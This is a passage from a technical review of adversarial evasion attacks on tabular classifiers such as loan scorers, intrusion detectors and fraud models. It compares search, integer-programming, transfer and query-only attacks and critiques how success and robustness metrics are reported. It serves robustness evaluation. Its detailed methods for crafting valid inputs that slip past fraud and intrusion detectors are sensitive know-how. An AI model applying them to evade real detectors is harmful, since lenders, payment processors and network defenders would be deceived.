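On LCLD, a longer search sometimes did worse. TabTransformer's robust accuracy was 7.9% after 100 generations but 10.5% after 1,000. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the survival step. When the first front contains more records than the population can hold, the algorithm selects among them by diversity, so it can discard records that already fool the model. With a population ten times larger, the search improved more slowly and took 3.4 times as long, but its success rate kept rising with the number of generations.

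### When to stop

A single robust accuracy after a fixed number of generations can't distinguish RLN from STG, so the evaluator should increase the effort until the success curve flattens, and report the curve. In practice, this takes five steps:

1. Save every valid adversarial example as soon as it appears, and note the generation. One long run then provides the whole curve, and the survival step can't erase a success.
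2. Keep doubling the number of generations until two doublings in a row each lower robust accuracy by less than a chosen amount, such as one point.
3. Look at the records that still resist. If the lowest score among their valid versions is still falling, continue.
4. Repeat the run with a larger population to see whether the curve flattens at the same level.
5. Plot the results of several runs with different random seeds, and give the number of model evaluations as well as the number of generations.

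The second step requires two doublings of the number of generations with almost no change in robust accuracy, because accuracy can nearly level off before it drops. RLN's robust accuracy fell by only 1.8 points between 50 and 100 generations, then by 69.9 points between 100 and 200. A tester who stopped after one doubling that changed accuracy by less than 2 points would have reported 94.0%.

The third step catches the same problem earlier. In a trial run on CTU-13, Simonetto and colleagues noticed that the misclassification objective was still falling slowly after 100 generations but had not reached the threshold, so they raised the limit to 1,000. A success rate alone doesn't show this progress, because a record whose score has fallen from 0.99 to 0.55 counts as a failure, just like one whose score hasn't changed.

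Random variation is largest where the curve of robust accuracy against generations is steepest. The 95% confidence interval for RLN's robust accuracy was 24.1% plus or minus 6.1 points after 200 generations, and the interval was within 0.1 points of zero after 1,000.

*SAGE-5GC* (2026), which tests detectors of abnormal traffic in 5G networks, uses a genetic algorithm that stops for each record at the first successful evasion or after a maximum number of generations. Stopping early saves model evaluations without changing the success rate. MoEvA2 always runs to the end, so it may find a smaller change or a lower score for records it has already attacked successfully. The choice of maximum still matters with early stopping, because it determines which records count as robust.

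Robust accuracy can level off above its true minimum even when an evolutionary search runs for many more generations. STG's robust accuracy on LCLD stayed between 53.5% and 53.7% from 50 generations to 1,000, but BF\* lowered it slightly further, to 53.0%.

The early part of the curve also shows how much work an attack takes. At 100 children per generation, 1,000 generations require 100,000 model evaluations for one record. A lender would presumably notice if these arrived as loan applications. On LCLD, MoEvA2 reached a success rate of 84% against an undefended network after 12 generations. It needed about 100 generations to reach the same rate against networks that Simonetto and colleagues had defended, either by retraining them on MoEvA2's adversarial examples or by adding new features and constraints.

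## Attacking tree ensembles and black-box models

MoEvA2 can attack a random forest because it needs only the model's scores, but it relies on chance to find the places where the score jumps. A tester who has the trees can read those places from the splits, while an attacker who sees only scores or decisions has to search for them by querying the model.

### Why estimated gradients also fail

The gradient of a tree ensemble is zero nearly everywhere, so an obvious workaround is to estimate a slope from the model's outputs. The ZOO attack raises one feature at a time by a small amount δ and measures the change in loss:

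slope for feature j ≈ ( loss(x with feature j raised by δ) − loss(x) ) / δ

With d features, one round takes d + 1 queries. If raising a feature by δ doesn't cross a split, the loss stays the same, so the estimated slope is zero.

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump on four security datasets. The last two attacks are explained below. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

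| Dataset | Model | No attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | XGBoost | 98.1 | 98.0 | 36.2 | 65.3 |
| | Random forest | 97.7 | 91.5 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| UNSW-NB15 (intrusions) | XGBoost | 97.4 | 88.6 | 29.9 | 80.6 |
| | Random forest | 96.4 | 80.6 | 18.4 | 84.4 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | XGBoost | 99.8 | 97.3 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| | Random forest | 99.8 | 67.9 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
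| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | XGBoost | 99.9 | 99.7 | 43.8 | 89.4 |
| | Random forest | 99.8 | 65.4 | 49.2 | 61.9 |

A tester who ran only ZOO would have concluded that XGBoost was almost immune on three of the four datasets. ZOO did not fail for lack of queries. On the phishing data it used 980 per budget, against 150 for Square Attack, and running it for ten times as many steps made no difference. A larger δ would cross more splits and might help. None of these attacks enforced domain constraints, so the table is more useful for choosing an attack than for estimating how many real phishing pages would evade detection.

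### Exact attacks by integer programming

Suppose a lender uses three small trees to score the loan of 10,000, which has an instalment of 332.14, for an applicant who earns 40,000. Each tree tests one condition and adds points to a total, and the lender approves the loan if the total is below zero.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount below 9,800? | −2 | +1 |
| Is the instalment below 330? | +2 | −1 |
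| Is the income below 42,000? | +1 | −1 |

The loan gets 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 point, so the lender rejects it.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to find the smallest change that reverses such a decision. They translate the trees into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear rules in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Here, p₁, p₂ and p₃ are 1 if the answers to the three questions are yes. The total is then

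−1 − 3p₁ + 3p₂ + 2p₃

and the solver looks for the cheapest set of answers that makes it negative. With the scaling used earlier, lowering the amount past 9,800 costs 0.005 and raising the income to 42,000 costs about 0.0133. The solver therefore picks a loan just under 9,800 with the old instalment, which gets −2 points.

Real trees apply several tests in a row, so the program also has a variable for each leaf (end point). Its rules make exactly one leaf active in each tree, the one that matches the test results. Other rules keep the results consistent, so that an amount below 9,000 also counts as below 9,800.

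Many domain constraints can be added to this program as linear rules. For an immutable feature, the evaluator fixes the answers to every question about it. For a one-hot feature with K columns, Kantchelian and colleagues require exactly K − 1 columns to be below 0.5. Relations between numeric features take more work, because the program records only the interval that contains each feature. To relate the amount to the instalment, the evaluator has to add variables for their values and rules that keep those values consistent with the answers.

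With the rate and the 36-month term fixed, the repayment formula is linear, and the instalment is 0.0332143 times the amount. Any loan below 9,800 now has an instalment below 325.50, so the second tree adds 2 points instead of subtracting 1 and the lender still rejects the loan. The smallest valid change is to raise the income to 42,000. If the term is mutable, the evaluator can solve the program once for each term. A mutable rate would make the formula non-linear, and the program could only approximate it.

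*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that the solver can minimize any linear objective, so an evaluator can replace distance with an estimate of what each change costs the attacker.

If the solver finds that the program has no solution, this proves that no allowed change can fool the model. A failed run of CAPGD or MoEvA2 does not prove this. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) used this method to test network-attack detectors on a corrected version of the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, such as the size and timing of its own packets, but not features that describe only the victim's replies. The program required whole-number features to stay whole numbers and each minimum, mean and maximum to stay in order.

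At a budget that lets a typical feature roughly double, at least 99.8% of attack flows had no evading version against a random forest, and 100.0% had none against XGBoost. At a budget that allows a fivefold change, the figures were 98.8% and 99.3%. The program left out some exact relations, such as bytes per second equaling total bytes divided by duration. Adding them could only reduce the attacker's options, so the proofs would still hold. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can change other features.

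The drawback is that the solver can be slow. Kantchelian and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every ensemble. On a model they had trained to resist attack, the solver was still running after a day.

### Searching combinations of leaves

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, gave up the guarantee for speed. Each leaf corresponds to a box in feature space, which contains all the records that reach it. A record reaches one leaf in each tree, and the ensemble's score is constant wherever those leaves' boxes overlap. The attack searches these combinations of leaves:

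1. Start from a record that the model already misclassifies.
2. List the combinations that differ in one tree's leaf and whose boxes still overlap.
3. Among those that the model still misclassifies, move to the one closest to the original record.
4. Stop when none is closer than the current one.

The next table compares this search with the exact program and with HopSkipJump on boosted trees. It shows the average largest change to any feature, with features scaled from 0 to 1, and the time per record.

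| Dataset | HopSkipJump | Leaf search | Exact program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.256 (0.07 s) | 0.235 (0.001 s) | 0.222 (0.013 s) |
| Web spam | 0.023 (0.4 s) | 0.001 (0.05 s) | 0.0008 (27.5 s) |
| Forest cover | 0.074 (0.2 s) | 0.032 (0.04 s) | 0.028 (10 min) |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.012 (0.2 s) | 0.004 (0.04 s) | 0.004 (52 min) |

The leaf search came within 25% of the smallest possible change on all four, but on images of digits its changes were about twice the minimum.

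The published search has no domain constraints. An evaluator could add them by skipping boxes that contain no valid records and measuring the distance to the nearest valid record in each remaining box. In the loan example, the search would skip the box with an amount below 9,800 and an instalment of at least 330, because an instalment of 330 corresponds to a loan of about 9,935.

Skipping boxes can also leave the search stuck. Switching a loan's purpose from car to medical changes two one-hot columns. If one tree splits on the first column and another tree splits on the second, the switch changes a leaf in both trees. A search that changes one leaf at a time would have to pass through a loan with two purposes or none, so the evaluator would have to let the search switch the whole category in one move.

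### Attacks that see only scores

Square Attack sets a random group of features to the edge of the budget and keeps the change if the loss rises. SimBA does much the same, one feature at a time. Zaro's version makes two passes over the 42 mutable features and tries adding and subtracting ε for each, which takes up to 168 trial queries per record.

An attack should check validity after proposing a change and before querying the model. For the loan, it would propose a new amount, recalculate the instalment, check the budget and the other rules, and only then query the model for a score. If the attacker knows the rules, this takes computing time but no extra queries. Discarding invalid proposals without repairing them is enough for a rule like "open accounts cannot exceed total accounts", but not for the repayment formula.

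ZOO's test records need the same repair. If the attack raises the amount by δ and recalculates the instalment, the estimated slope includes the effect of both changes, and the attack doesn't have to query the model separately for the instalment.

Zaro measured how much repair weakens an attack. Without repair, altered flows broke a typical relation between features 74% to 93% of the time. Recalculating the dependent features after every step changed the detection rates under SimBA at the largest budget by at most 2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Repair may weaken attacks more on tables where a dependent feature influences the score more strongly.

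### Attacks that see only decisions

Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump start from a misclassified record and move it towards the original. Boundary Attack takes random steps and keeps those that bring the record closer to the original while leaving it misclassified. HopSkipJump uses binary search to find a point on the decision boundary between the two records. It then tries random changes near that point to estimate which direction leads deeper into the wrong class.

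HopSkipJump needs many queries, between 100 and 632 per iteration according to Zhang and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues ran it on only part of their financial benchmark because it requires so much computation. It also tends to get stuck on tree ensembles, whose decision boundaries are jagged. On the forest cover data, its average change was more than twice the minimum needed to fool the model, which would make the model look more robust than it is.

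For a constrained test, the starting record should be valid, for example a real approved loan with the same immutable values as the original. If two valid loans have the same rate and term, every loan that binary search produces between them also satisfies the repayment formula, because a linear rule that holds at both ends holds in between. But the midpoint between a 36-month loan and a 60-month loan is a 48-month loan, which the lender doesn't offer. The attack therefore has to round the term and any whole-number features, then recalculate the instalment, before each query. Silva and colleagues restore whole numbers and one-hot columns this way in the constrained versions of their black-box attacks.

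### Attacks that follow patterns in data

*Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) presents A2PM, a method designed for network traffic that restricts its changes to patterns learned from data. According to the survey *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), interval patterns keep numerical features within limits, and combination patterns keep categories coherent. A2PM learns separate patterns for each class, so altered botnet traffic should still look like botnet traffic.

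It needs very few attempts. *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) stopped after 15 iterations, and *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) after 30. However, the attacker needs representative data to learn from. Intervals and combinations can't express an exact equation, so a tester with such a constraint should check the output against it.

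### Attacks through a surrogate

A transfer attack alters records to fool a surrogate model, then submits them to the target. The attacker runs the validity checks on their own computer and queries the target only once per record. Training the surrogate requires queries beforehand if it uses the target's outputs, but not if it uses similar data.

Elizalde, AlSabeh and colleagues, in *Evaluating White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Encrypted DGA and DNS Tunneling Detection*, applied this to detectors of malware that hides its communication in encrypted DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. They attacked a small neural network and tested the altered records on a random forest of five trees. PGD's transfer success was about 80% when the target class was ordinary web traffic, but only 30% to 35% when it was legitimate encrypted DNS.

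These figures come from plain PGD, which kept features within their usual ranges but ignored the relations between them. To produce more realistic records, the researchers also ran PGD on the latent codes of a variational autoencoder. The table shows the results on the neural network.

| Target class | Attack | Success | Constraints broken per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate encrypted DNS | PGD | 92.3% | 5.01 |
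| | PGD on latent codes | 52.5% | 3.43 |
| Ordinary web traffic | PGD | 99.9% | 5.07 |
| | PGD on latent codes | 20.7% | 3.72 |

The autoencoder reduced violations by about 30%, but no altered record satisfied every constraint, so the valid success rate was zero for both attacks. In the most common violation, the client and server packet counts did not add up to 16, the number of packets in each record. Recalculating one count from the other would fix this. Training may also have done little to make the autoencoder learn such relations, because its latent code had 16 numbers, as many as the record had features.

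Transfer can also fail almost completely. When Zaro attacked a surrogate network with PGD at the largest budget, the random forest still detected 100.0% of the altered flows and XGBoost detected 99.9%.

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. One neural target detected 75.8% of the flows altered using the surrogate, but only 22.0% of those altered by PGD using the target's own gradients.

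Nassiri and colleagues had more success against XGBoost on another version of the same dataset. At a budget of 0.30, their transferred changes altered the model's predictions 38.5 percentage points more often than random noise of the same size. They had removed seven features that were too informative on their own, four of which describe the server's replies, and their attack could change all the others. Zaro suspects that the trees in the other study resisted attack because they relied on features like these, which the attacker could not change. The contrast fits that explanation, although the two studies also scaled the features and set the decision thresholds differently.

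### Tabular foundation models as targets

A tabular foundation model predicts from labelled example rows, called its context, so an attacker needs both the context and the weights to compute its exact gradients. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* gave the attacker both and tested TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, with up to 10,000 context rows and a budget of 0.5. Each table cell shows the percentage of records in the attacked class that the model classified correctly with no attack, under CAPGD, and under CAA. CAPGD cannot run on the tree ensembles.

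| Model | LCLD | Phishing addresses | WiDS (intensive care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 59.7 → 22.4 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 47.6 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 49.2 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 18.5 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 82.9 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 38.2 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → n/a → 10.3 | 97.4 → n/a → 16.3 | 80.4 → n/a → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → n/a → 27.5 | 95.9 → n/a → 48.3 | 49.3 → n/a → 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 → 56.1 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 71.5 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 64.2 → 63.6 |

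The foundation models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost and far more vulnerable than STG, the most robust network. TabICL's robust accuracy of 82.9% on phishing addresses under CAPGD overstated its robustness, since the evolutionary stage of CAA cut it to 20.2%. The CAA figures for phishing addresses are also too high, because raising the search from 50 to 200 generations more than halved the robust accuracy of both foundation models.

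The same study tried to defend the models by replacing context rows with attacked versions, without changing the weights. This raised TabPFN's accuracy under CAA on LCLD from 9.0% to 41.2%. Altering the context with CAPGD, which takes less compute, raised accuracy under CAA to only 14.7%.

Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly studied other kinds of disturbance. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found TabPFN stable on wide, noisy and partly mislabelled tables. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under eight manipulations, such as adding noise columns, and TabPFN had the higher average score under each. Neither paper's manipulations are constrained evasion attacks, so the results don't contradict the table above.

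Nassiri and colleagues tested evasion attacks without enforcing relations between features, and compared them with random noise. On CIC-IDS2017, the attack on TabICL beat noise by 35.1 points at a budget of 0.05 but by only 0.6 points at 0.50. Noise alone fooled the model almost as often at the larger budget, so the high success rate there is little evidence that the attack itself is effective.

### Foundation models as surrogates

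Foundation models make convenient surrogates because they need no training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* took the records that CAA had altered for one model and gave them to others. These are the resulting accuracies of the two tree ensembles, in per cent, with the random forest first and XGBoost second:

| CAA attacked | LCLD | Phishing addresses | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean records) | 64.6 / 67.9 | 95.9 / 97.4 | 49.3 / 80.4 |
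| The target itself | 27.5 / 10.3 | 48.3 / 16.3 | 11.0 / 35.7 |
| The other tree ensemble | 39.2 / 42.1 | 78.8 / 63.0 | 33.6 / 72.3 |
| TabPFN | 30.8 / 32.7 | 82.2 / 53.1 | 29.0 / 57.3 |
| TabICL | 34.8 / 36.8 | 86.5 / 61.3 | 27.7 / 56.7 |
| VIME (a neural network) | 6.5 / 10.2 | 80.5 / 72.9 | 42.6 / 66.5 |

Attacks made on a foundation model usually transferred better to a tree ensemble than attacks made on the other tree ensemble did. Attacks made on foundation models transferred less well to some neural networks, and STG lost fewer than four points on every dataset.

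On LCLD, records altered to fool VIME left the random forest with an accuracy of 6.5%, while attacking the forest directly left it with 27.5%, so the direct attack must have missed many valid adversarial examples. On a tree ensemble, CAA runs only MoEvA2, which doesn't recalculate the instalment, whereas on VIME it also runs CAPGD, which does. An evaluator with access to a forest should therefore still try records altered to fool a surrogate model.

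An attacker can succeed without the target's exact context, but less often. On LCLD, attacks on TabPFN that used the target's own context reduced its accuracy to 9.2%. Accuracy was 32.6% when the attacks used other rows from the same source, and 46.0% when they used a tenth of the target's context. On WiDS, the three figures were much closer, at 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%.

### Attackers who do not know the constraints

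All the validity checks described so far assume that the attacker knows the rules. An attacker who doesn't can learn some of them from data, with the errors discussed earlier, or submit records and see which ones the system rejects. When the system rejects a record before it reaches the model, the attacker uses up a submission and learns nothing about the model's score. If 1% of an attack's proposals are valid, obtaining 150 scores takes about 15,000 submissions.

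A rejection reveals that the record broke at least one rule. If the record differs from an accepted one in a single field, the attacker also learns that the new value is out of range or conflicts with another field. An error message that names the rule reveals much more. Some systems may return the same "declined" for invalid records and for risky ones. A label-only attack would then treat both as one class and search along the edge of the valid, approved region. This can work for limits and inequalities even if the attacker never learns the rules. The attack would make almost no progress with the repayment formula, because nearly every random change would be declined.

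To test how an attacker who doesn't know the validity rules would fare against a system that checks its inputs, an experiment needs a validator in front of the model and a count of every submission, including rejected ones. Rajhans and Khawarev, like Elizalde and colleagues, let their models classify invalid records, so their success rates don't measure this.

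## How attack results overstate or understate vulnerability

A tester who doesn't check whether records are valid can report a 100% success rate for an attack that never produced a valid one. With a validity check, the same attack would score 0%, although a better attack might succeed every time. To interpret a result, a reader needs to know what counts as a success and how thoroughly the attack searched for valid records.

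### Five scores from one test

Suppose a tester takes 125 bad loans. The model already approves 25 of them, so the tester attacks the other 100. The attack returns one altered version of each loan, within the perturbation budget.

| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model now approves | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Model still rejects | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

This table is enough to calculate five scores:

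- The misclassification rate is 60%, because the model approves 60 of the 100 altered loans.
- The validity rate is 40%.
- The valid success rate is 12%, because only 12 loans are both valid and misclassified.
- The filtered success rate is the share of misclassified records that are valid, here 12 out of 60, or 20%.
- Robust accuracy is 70.4%. The 88 failed attacks count as correct rejections, and 88 is 70.4% of 125. Without an attack, accuracy was 80%.

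In this scheme, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the valid success rate, or 0.8 × 0.88. Low robust accuracy can therefore result more from low clean accuracy than from a strong attack. For example, Simonetto and colleagues found that CAPGD reduced STG's accuracy on LCLD from 66.4% to 55.5%, so the attack succeeded on about 16% of the loans that STG had classified correctly.

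The tester could also calculate accuracy on the 40 valid outputs alone, which gives 70%, or on all 100 outputs, valid or not, which gives 40%. Neither figure measures how well the model withstands valid attacks. If the tester drops the invalid outputs, each model's score also covers a different set of records, which was the problem with the comparison of kernel machines.

The filtered success rate measures what share of an attack's apparent successes are valid records, so it is easy to misread without a count of successes. An attack that fools the model only once in 100 attempts scores 100% if that one record is valid.

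### The 2022 comparison

When Simonetto and colleagues introduced C-PGD and MoEvA2, they reported the misclassification rate, validity rate and valid success rate, each as a percentage of the attacked records. Their validity rate also requires the altered record to be within the perturbation budget. They attacked 4,000 bad loans, 389 botnet records, 1,308 malware files and 1,129 phishing addresses. For random forests, they replaced the gradient attacks with the Papernot attack, a 2016 method that does not account for constraints.

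| Model and dataset | Attack | Valid | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LCLD | PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 |
| | PGD, then a solver | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| | MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| Neural network, CTU-13 | PGD | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| | PGD, then a solver | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | C-PGD | 0.00 | 17.57 | 0.00 |
| | MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
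| Random forest, LCLD | Papernot | 0.00 | 11.86 | 0.00 |
| | MoEvA2 | 99.98 | 61.84 | 41.51 |
| Random forest, CTU-13 | Papernot | 79.36 | 13.02 | 0.00 |
| | MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 7.62 | 5.41 |
| Random forest, malware | Papernot | 0.00 | 51.99 | 0.00 |
| | MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 39.30 |
| Random forest, phishing | Papernot | 84.23 | 11.25 | 8.50 |
| | MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 32.06 | 31.89 |

Plain PGD fooled the CTU-13 network with every record, but none of those records was valid, so its 100% success rate doesn't show whether botnet traffic could evade the network. MoEvA2 found a valid evasion for all 389 records. PGD's 100% therefore matched the network's vulnerability only by accident, and discarding the invalid records and reporting 0% would have badly understated it.

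Adding constraints to the attack did not always fix this. C-PGD, which penalizes broken constraints, also scored 0% on this network. The solver made every PGD record valid but undid every misclassification.

Ignoring constraints did not overstate the LCLD network's vulnerability. PGD's misclassification rate was 22.2%, far below MoEvA2's valid success rate of 97.48%. A perfect attack without constraints would succeed at least as often as any attack with them, but PGD was weak here, so its misclassification rate was not an upper limit on valid success.

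The last column also can't be calculated from the other two. MoEvA2 found a valid version and a misclassified version of every malware file, but it found a version that was both for only 39.3% of the files. Its validity rates near 100% mean little, since the search starts from valid copies of the original record.

### High robust accuracy from false alarms

Robust accuracy usually covers only the attacked class, so a model can score well by assigning almost everything to that class. In an extreme case from TabularBench, Simonetto trained a network on CTU-13 with added synthetic data, and it labelled all the traffic as botnet traffic. It detected every botnet record and no botnet could evade it, but its overall accuracy of 0.7% made it unusable.

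TabNet's results on phishing addresses are a less obvious case. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked records, raised its robust accuracy from 11.0% to 91.8%, the highest of the five networks trained without synthetic data. But its overall accuracy on clean addresses fell from 94.6% to 70.0%. Half the addresses in the dataset are legitimate, so these figures imply that the share of legitimate addresses it flagged as phishing rose from about 4% to 59%. STG reached nearly the same robust accuracy, 90.0%, while flagging about 22% of legitimate addresses.

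High robust accuracy can also come from a limited search. The five ordinary networks in the malware tests kept 93% to 97% robust accuracy under CAA, and Simonetto describes the malware models as completely robust. Yet the 2022 tests, with a smaller budget and the same number of generations, found valid evasions for 39.3% of malware files against a random forest. The networks may be more robust than the forest, but a longer search would be a sensible check because RLN's apparent robustness on CTU-13 disappeared after more generations.

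### FraudBench

Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench (August 2026) to measure how much the handling of constraints affects the result. They used four financial datasets and three random seeds, with a tenth of each dataset to save computing time. Within each comparison they kept the records, the trained neural network and the budget the same. The budget was an L∞ distance of 0.1 on standardized features, and each attack had ten steps. They compared four procedures:

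- **Unconstrained:** run the attack without any constraints and score all its outputs.
- **Filtered:** take the same outputs and exclude the invalid ones.
- **Repaired:** repair selected constraints after every step of the attack.
- **Repaired and masked:** also block changes to fields the attacker can't control.

On LCLD, the repair recalculates the instalment from the amount, rate and term. On IEEE-CIS (online payments) and Sparkov (simulated card payments), it restores one-hot columns by setting the largest entry to 1. The fourth dataset, CCFD, contains card payments whose columns are anonymized mixtures of the original features. Nobody can write meaningful rules for these columns, so CCFD served as a control, and filtering left its results unchanged, as expected.

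The table shows the average number of valid records on which the network's prediction changed. A filter can't create new valid records, so the first row for each dataset covers both the unconstrained and filtered procedures.

| Dataset | Procedure | Outputs that are valid | Valid prediction changes | Filtered success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | Unconstrained or filtered | 0.1% | 3.7 | 0.1% |
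| | Repaired | 77.6% | 2,071.0 | 73.2% |
| | Repaired and masked | 100% | 2,832.3 | 100% |
| IEEE-CIS | Unconstrained or filtered | 0% | 0.0 | 0% |
| | Repaired | 45.3% | 93.7 | 47.4% |
| | Repaired and masked | 100% | 4.3 | 100% |
| Sparkov | Unconstrained or filtered | 0% | 0.0 | 0% |
| | Repaired | 100% | 17.0 | 100% |
| | Repaired and masked | 100% | 13.0 | 100% |

(The percentages in the unconstrained rows are from before filtering.)

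A tester who filtered the LCLD results would have found about four valid changes per run and might have approved the network. Recalculating the instalment during the attack and restricting the mutable fields would have produced more than 2,800.

Taking fields away from the attacker increased the number of successes on LCLD because it made all of them valid, though the attack was no better at fooling the network. If 2,071.0 valid changes are 73.2% of all changes, the repaired attack changed about 2,830 predictions in total, almost exactly as many as the masked attack. Some of those changes were probably invalid because the repair only fixed the instalment, so the attack could still break other rules, for example by raising open accounts above total accounts. The mask freezes fields like these because an applicant can't edit credit-bureau records, so the attack can no longer break their rules.

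On IEEE-CIS, the mask had the opposite effect. The repaired attack changed about 198 predictions, of which 93.7 were valid, and the mask cut the number of valid changes to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the attacker losing access to many of the features that drive the predictions. They call the mask conservative. If a real fraudster can indirectly influence some of the features it freezes, the true number is higher.

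The repaired attacks on the two payment datasets may also miss valid changes of category. If the one-hot columns keep their values of 0 and 1, a budget of 0.1 is too small for the repair to switch a category. The repaired attacks would then change only numerical features, and the test would not cover a fraudster who picks a different type of purchase.

FraudBench reports counts without the number of records attacked, so its results can't be converted directly into valid success rates or compared across datasets of different sizes. Counts within a dataset are comparable, and the paper's main argument relies on those.

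### What "unmodified CAPGD" means in FraudBench

CAPGD, as Simonetto and colleagues defined it, penalizes and repairs broken constraints. Zeng and colleagues describe the attack behind the unconstrained and filtered results as "unmodified CAPGD", so readers could easily misread the 3.7 as evidence that CAPGD produces almost no valid loans.

The FraudBench paper states that this procedure enforces no domain constraint during the attack. That amounts to running CAPGD with an empty list of constraints, which removes the penalties and the repair and leaves an adaptive version of PGD. The instalment repair that raised the count to 2,071.0 does the same job as CAPGD's own repair operator. The comparison therefore shows the effect of switching constraints on, but not that FraudBench's attack is better than the original CAPGD. The benchmark leaves a comparison with CAA and MoEvA2 to future work.

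### How filtering changes the ranking of models

FraudBench measures predictive damage mainly with PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which shows how well a model's scores rank the rare class above the common one. A perfect ranking has a PR-AUC of 1, and a random ranking has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the rare class's share of the data, which is 0.20 for LCLD.

On LCLD, the network's PR-AUC fell from 0.308 without an attack to 0.105 under the unconstrained attack and both repaired versions. Because 20% of the loans were bad, the worst possible ranking scores about 0.11, so the attacks had pushed nearly every bad loan below every good one. PR-AUC could fall no further, so it did not reflect the difference between 3.7 and 2,832.3 valid changes.

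Zeng and colleagues also used Square Attack to compare the network with XGBoost and with an ensemble that averages the predictions of a network, XGBoost and a logistic regression. Each cell shows the PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack, followed by the PR-AUC after filtering.

| Dataset | Network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 → 0.432 | 0.037 → 0.548 | 0.063 → 0.516 |
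| LCLD | 0.121 → 0.305 | 0.179 → 0.360 | 0.139 → 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 → 0.625 | 0.109 → 0.678 | 0.074 → 0.507 |
| CCFD | 0.651 → 0.651 | 0.774 → 0.774 | 0.728 → 0.728 |

On IEEE-CIS, filtering moves the network from first to last and XGBoost from last to first. On LCLD, the ensemble overtakes XGBoost by only 0.007. On Sparkov, XGBoost stays first, and the network and the ensemble swap places.

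The filtered scores probably reflect performance without an attack more than robustness. The network's clean scores on the first three datasets were 0.433, 0.308 and 0.626, almost identical to its filtered scores. The paper describes the filter as discarding invalid records, but this can't be the whole procedure, because no altered record was valid in the CAPGD test on IEEE-CIS, and discarding them all would have left nothing to score. The filtered score in that test was 0.433, the same as the clean score, which suggests that the software put the original records back. If so, the filter favors the model that was best before the attack, or the one on which the attack produced the most invalid records.

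Neither ranking is a reliable basis for choosing between these models. The unconstrained ranking counts impossible records as successful attacks, and the filtered ranking depends on an attack that rarely produces valid records. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with repairs, so their comparison doesn't establish which model best resists valid records produced by Square Attack.

TabularBench supports the same caution for neural networks. Among normally trained networks, Simonetto found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore constraints and robustness to attacks that respect them. TabularBench also concludes that ignoring constraints overstates robustness. The opposite would be expected, because constraints can only restrict an attacker. The result may arise because TabularBench replaces invalid outputs with the original records and counts them as correctly classified,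 so an attack that ignores constraints mostly fails.

### AURORA

AURORA (November 2026), the evaluator by Silva and colleagues, gives invalid records less weight instead of excluding them. Their test used 1,000 records from a network intrusion dataset and one model, CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting. The model used four features: bytes sent, longest gap between packets, protocol and connection state. Its clean accuracy was 99.3%.

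Without constraints, HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of predictions. Many of the records it produced were invalid, with values up to 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. AURORA's adjustment cut the figure to 0.12%. A constrained version, which rounded integers and restored one-hot columns after the attack finished, changed 42.9% of predictions, and the adjustment left this figure unchanged.

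The adjustment starts from a threshold for an acceptable change, which is 2 for each categorical feature plus the medians of the numerical features. Here it came to 4.03. Switching one category counts as a distance of 2, so an attack can switch both categories without any discount. If the distance exceeds the threshold by x, and x is larger than the threshold itself, AURORA multiplies the score by

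threshold / (20 · (x − threshold / 2))

The unconstrained records had a typical distance of 147.22, so x is 143.19 and the multiplier is about 0.0014. Multiplying 81.8% by this gives 0.12%.

The 0.12% score suggests that the unconstrained attack was unsuitable for this table. It is not the share of records that were valid evasions, because the formula never reaches zero and would give a small positive score even to an attack that produced only invalid records.

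AURORA also computes a robustness score from 0 to 100 by subtracting the average of three scores from 100: the adjusted misclassification rate, the adjusted success rate for attacks aimed at the benign class, and the relative loss of accuracy. One version averages each of the three scores over all attacks, and the other uses the strongest result for each.

| Attacks | Average over attacks | Strongest results |
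|---|---|---|
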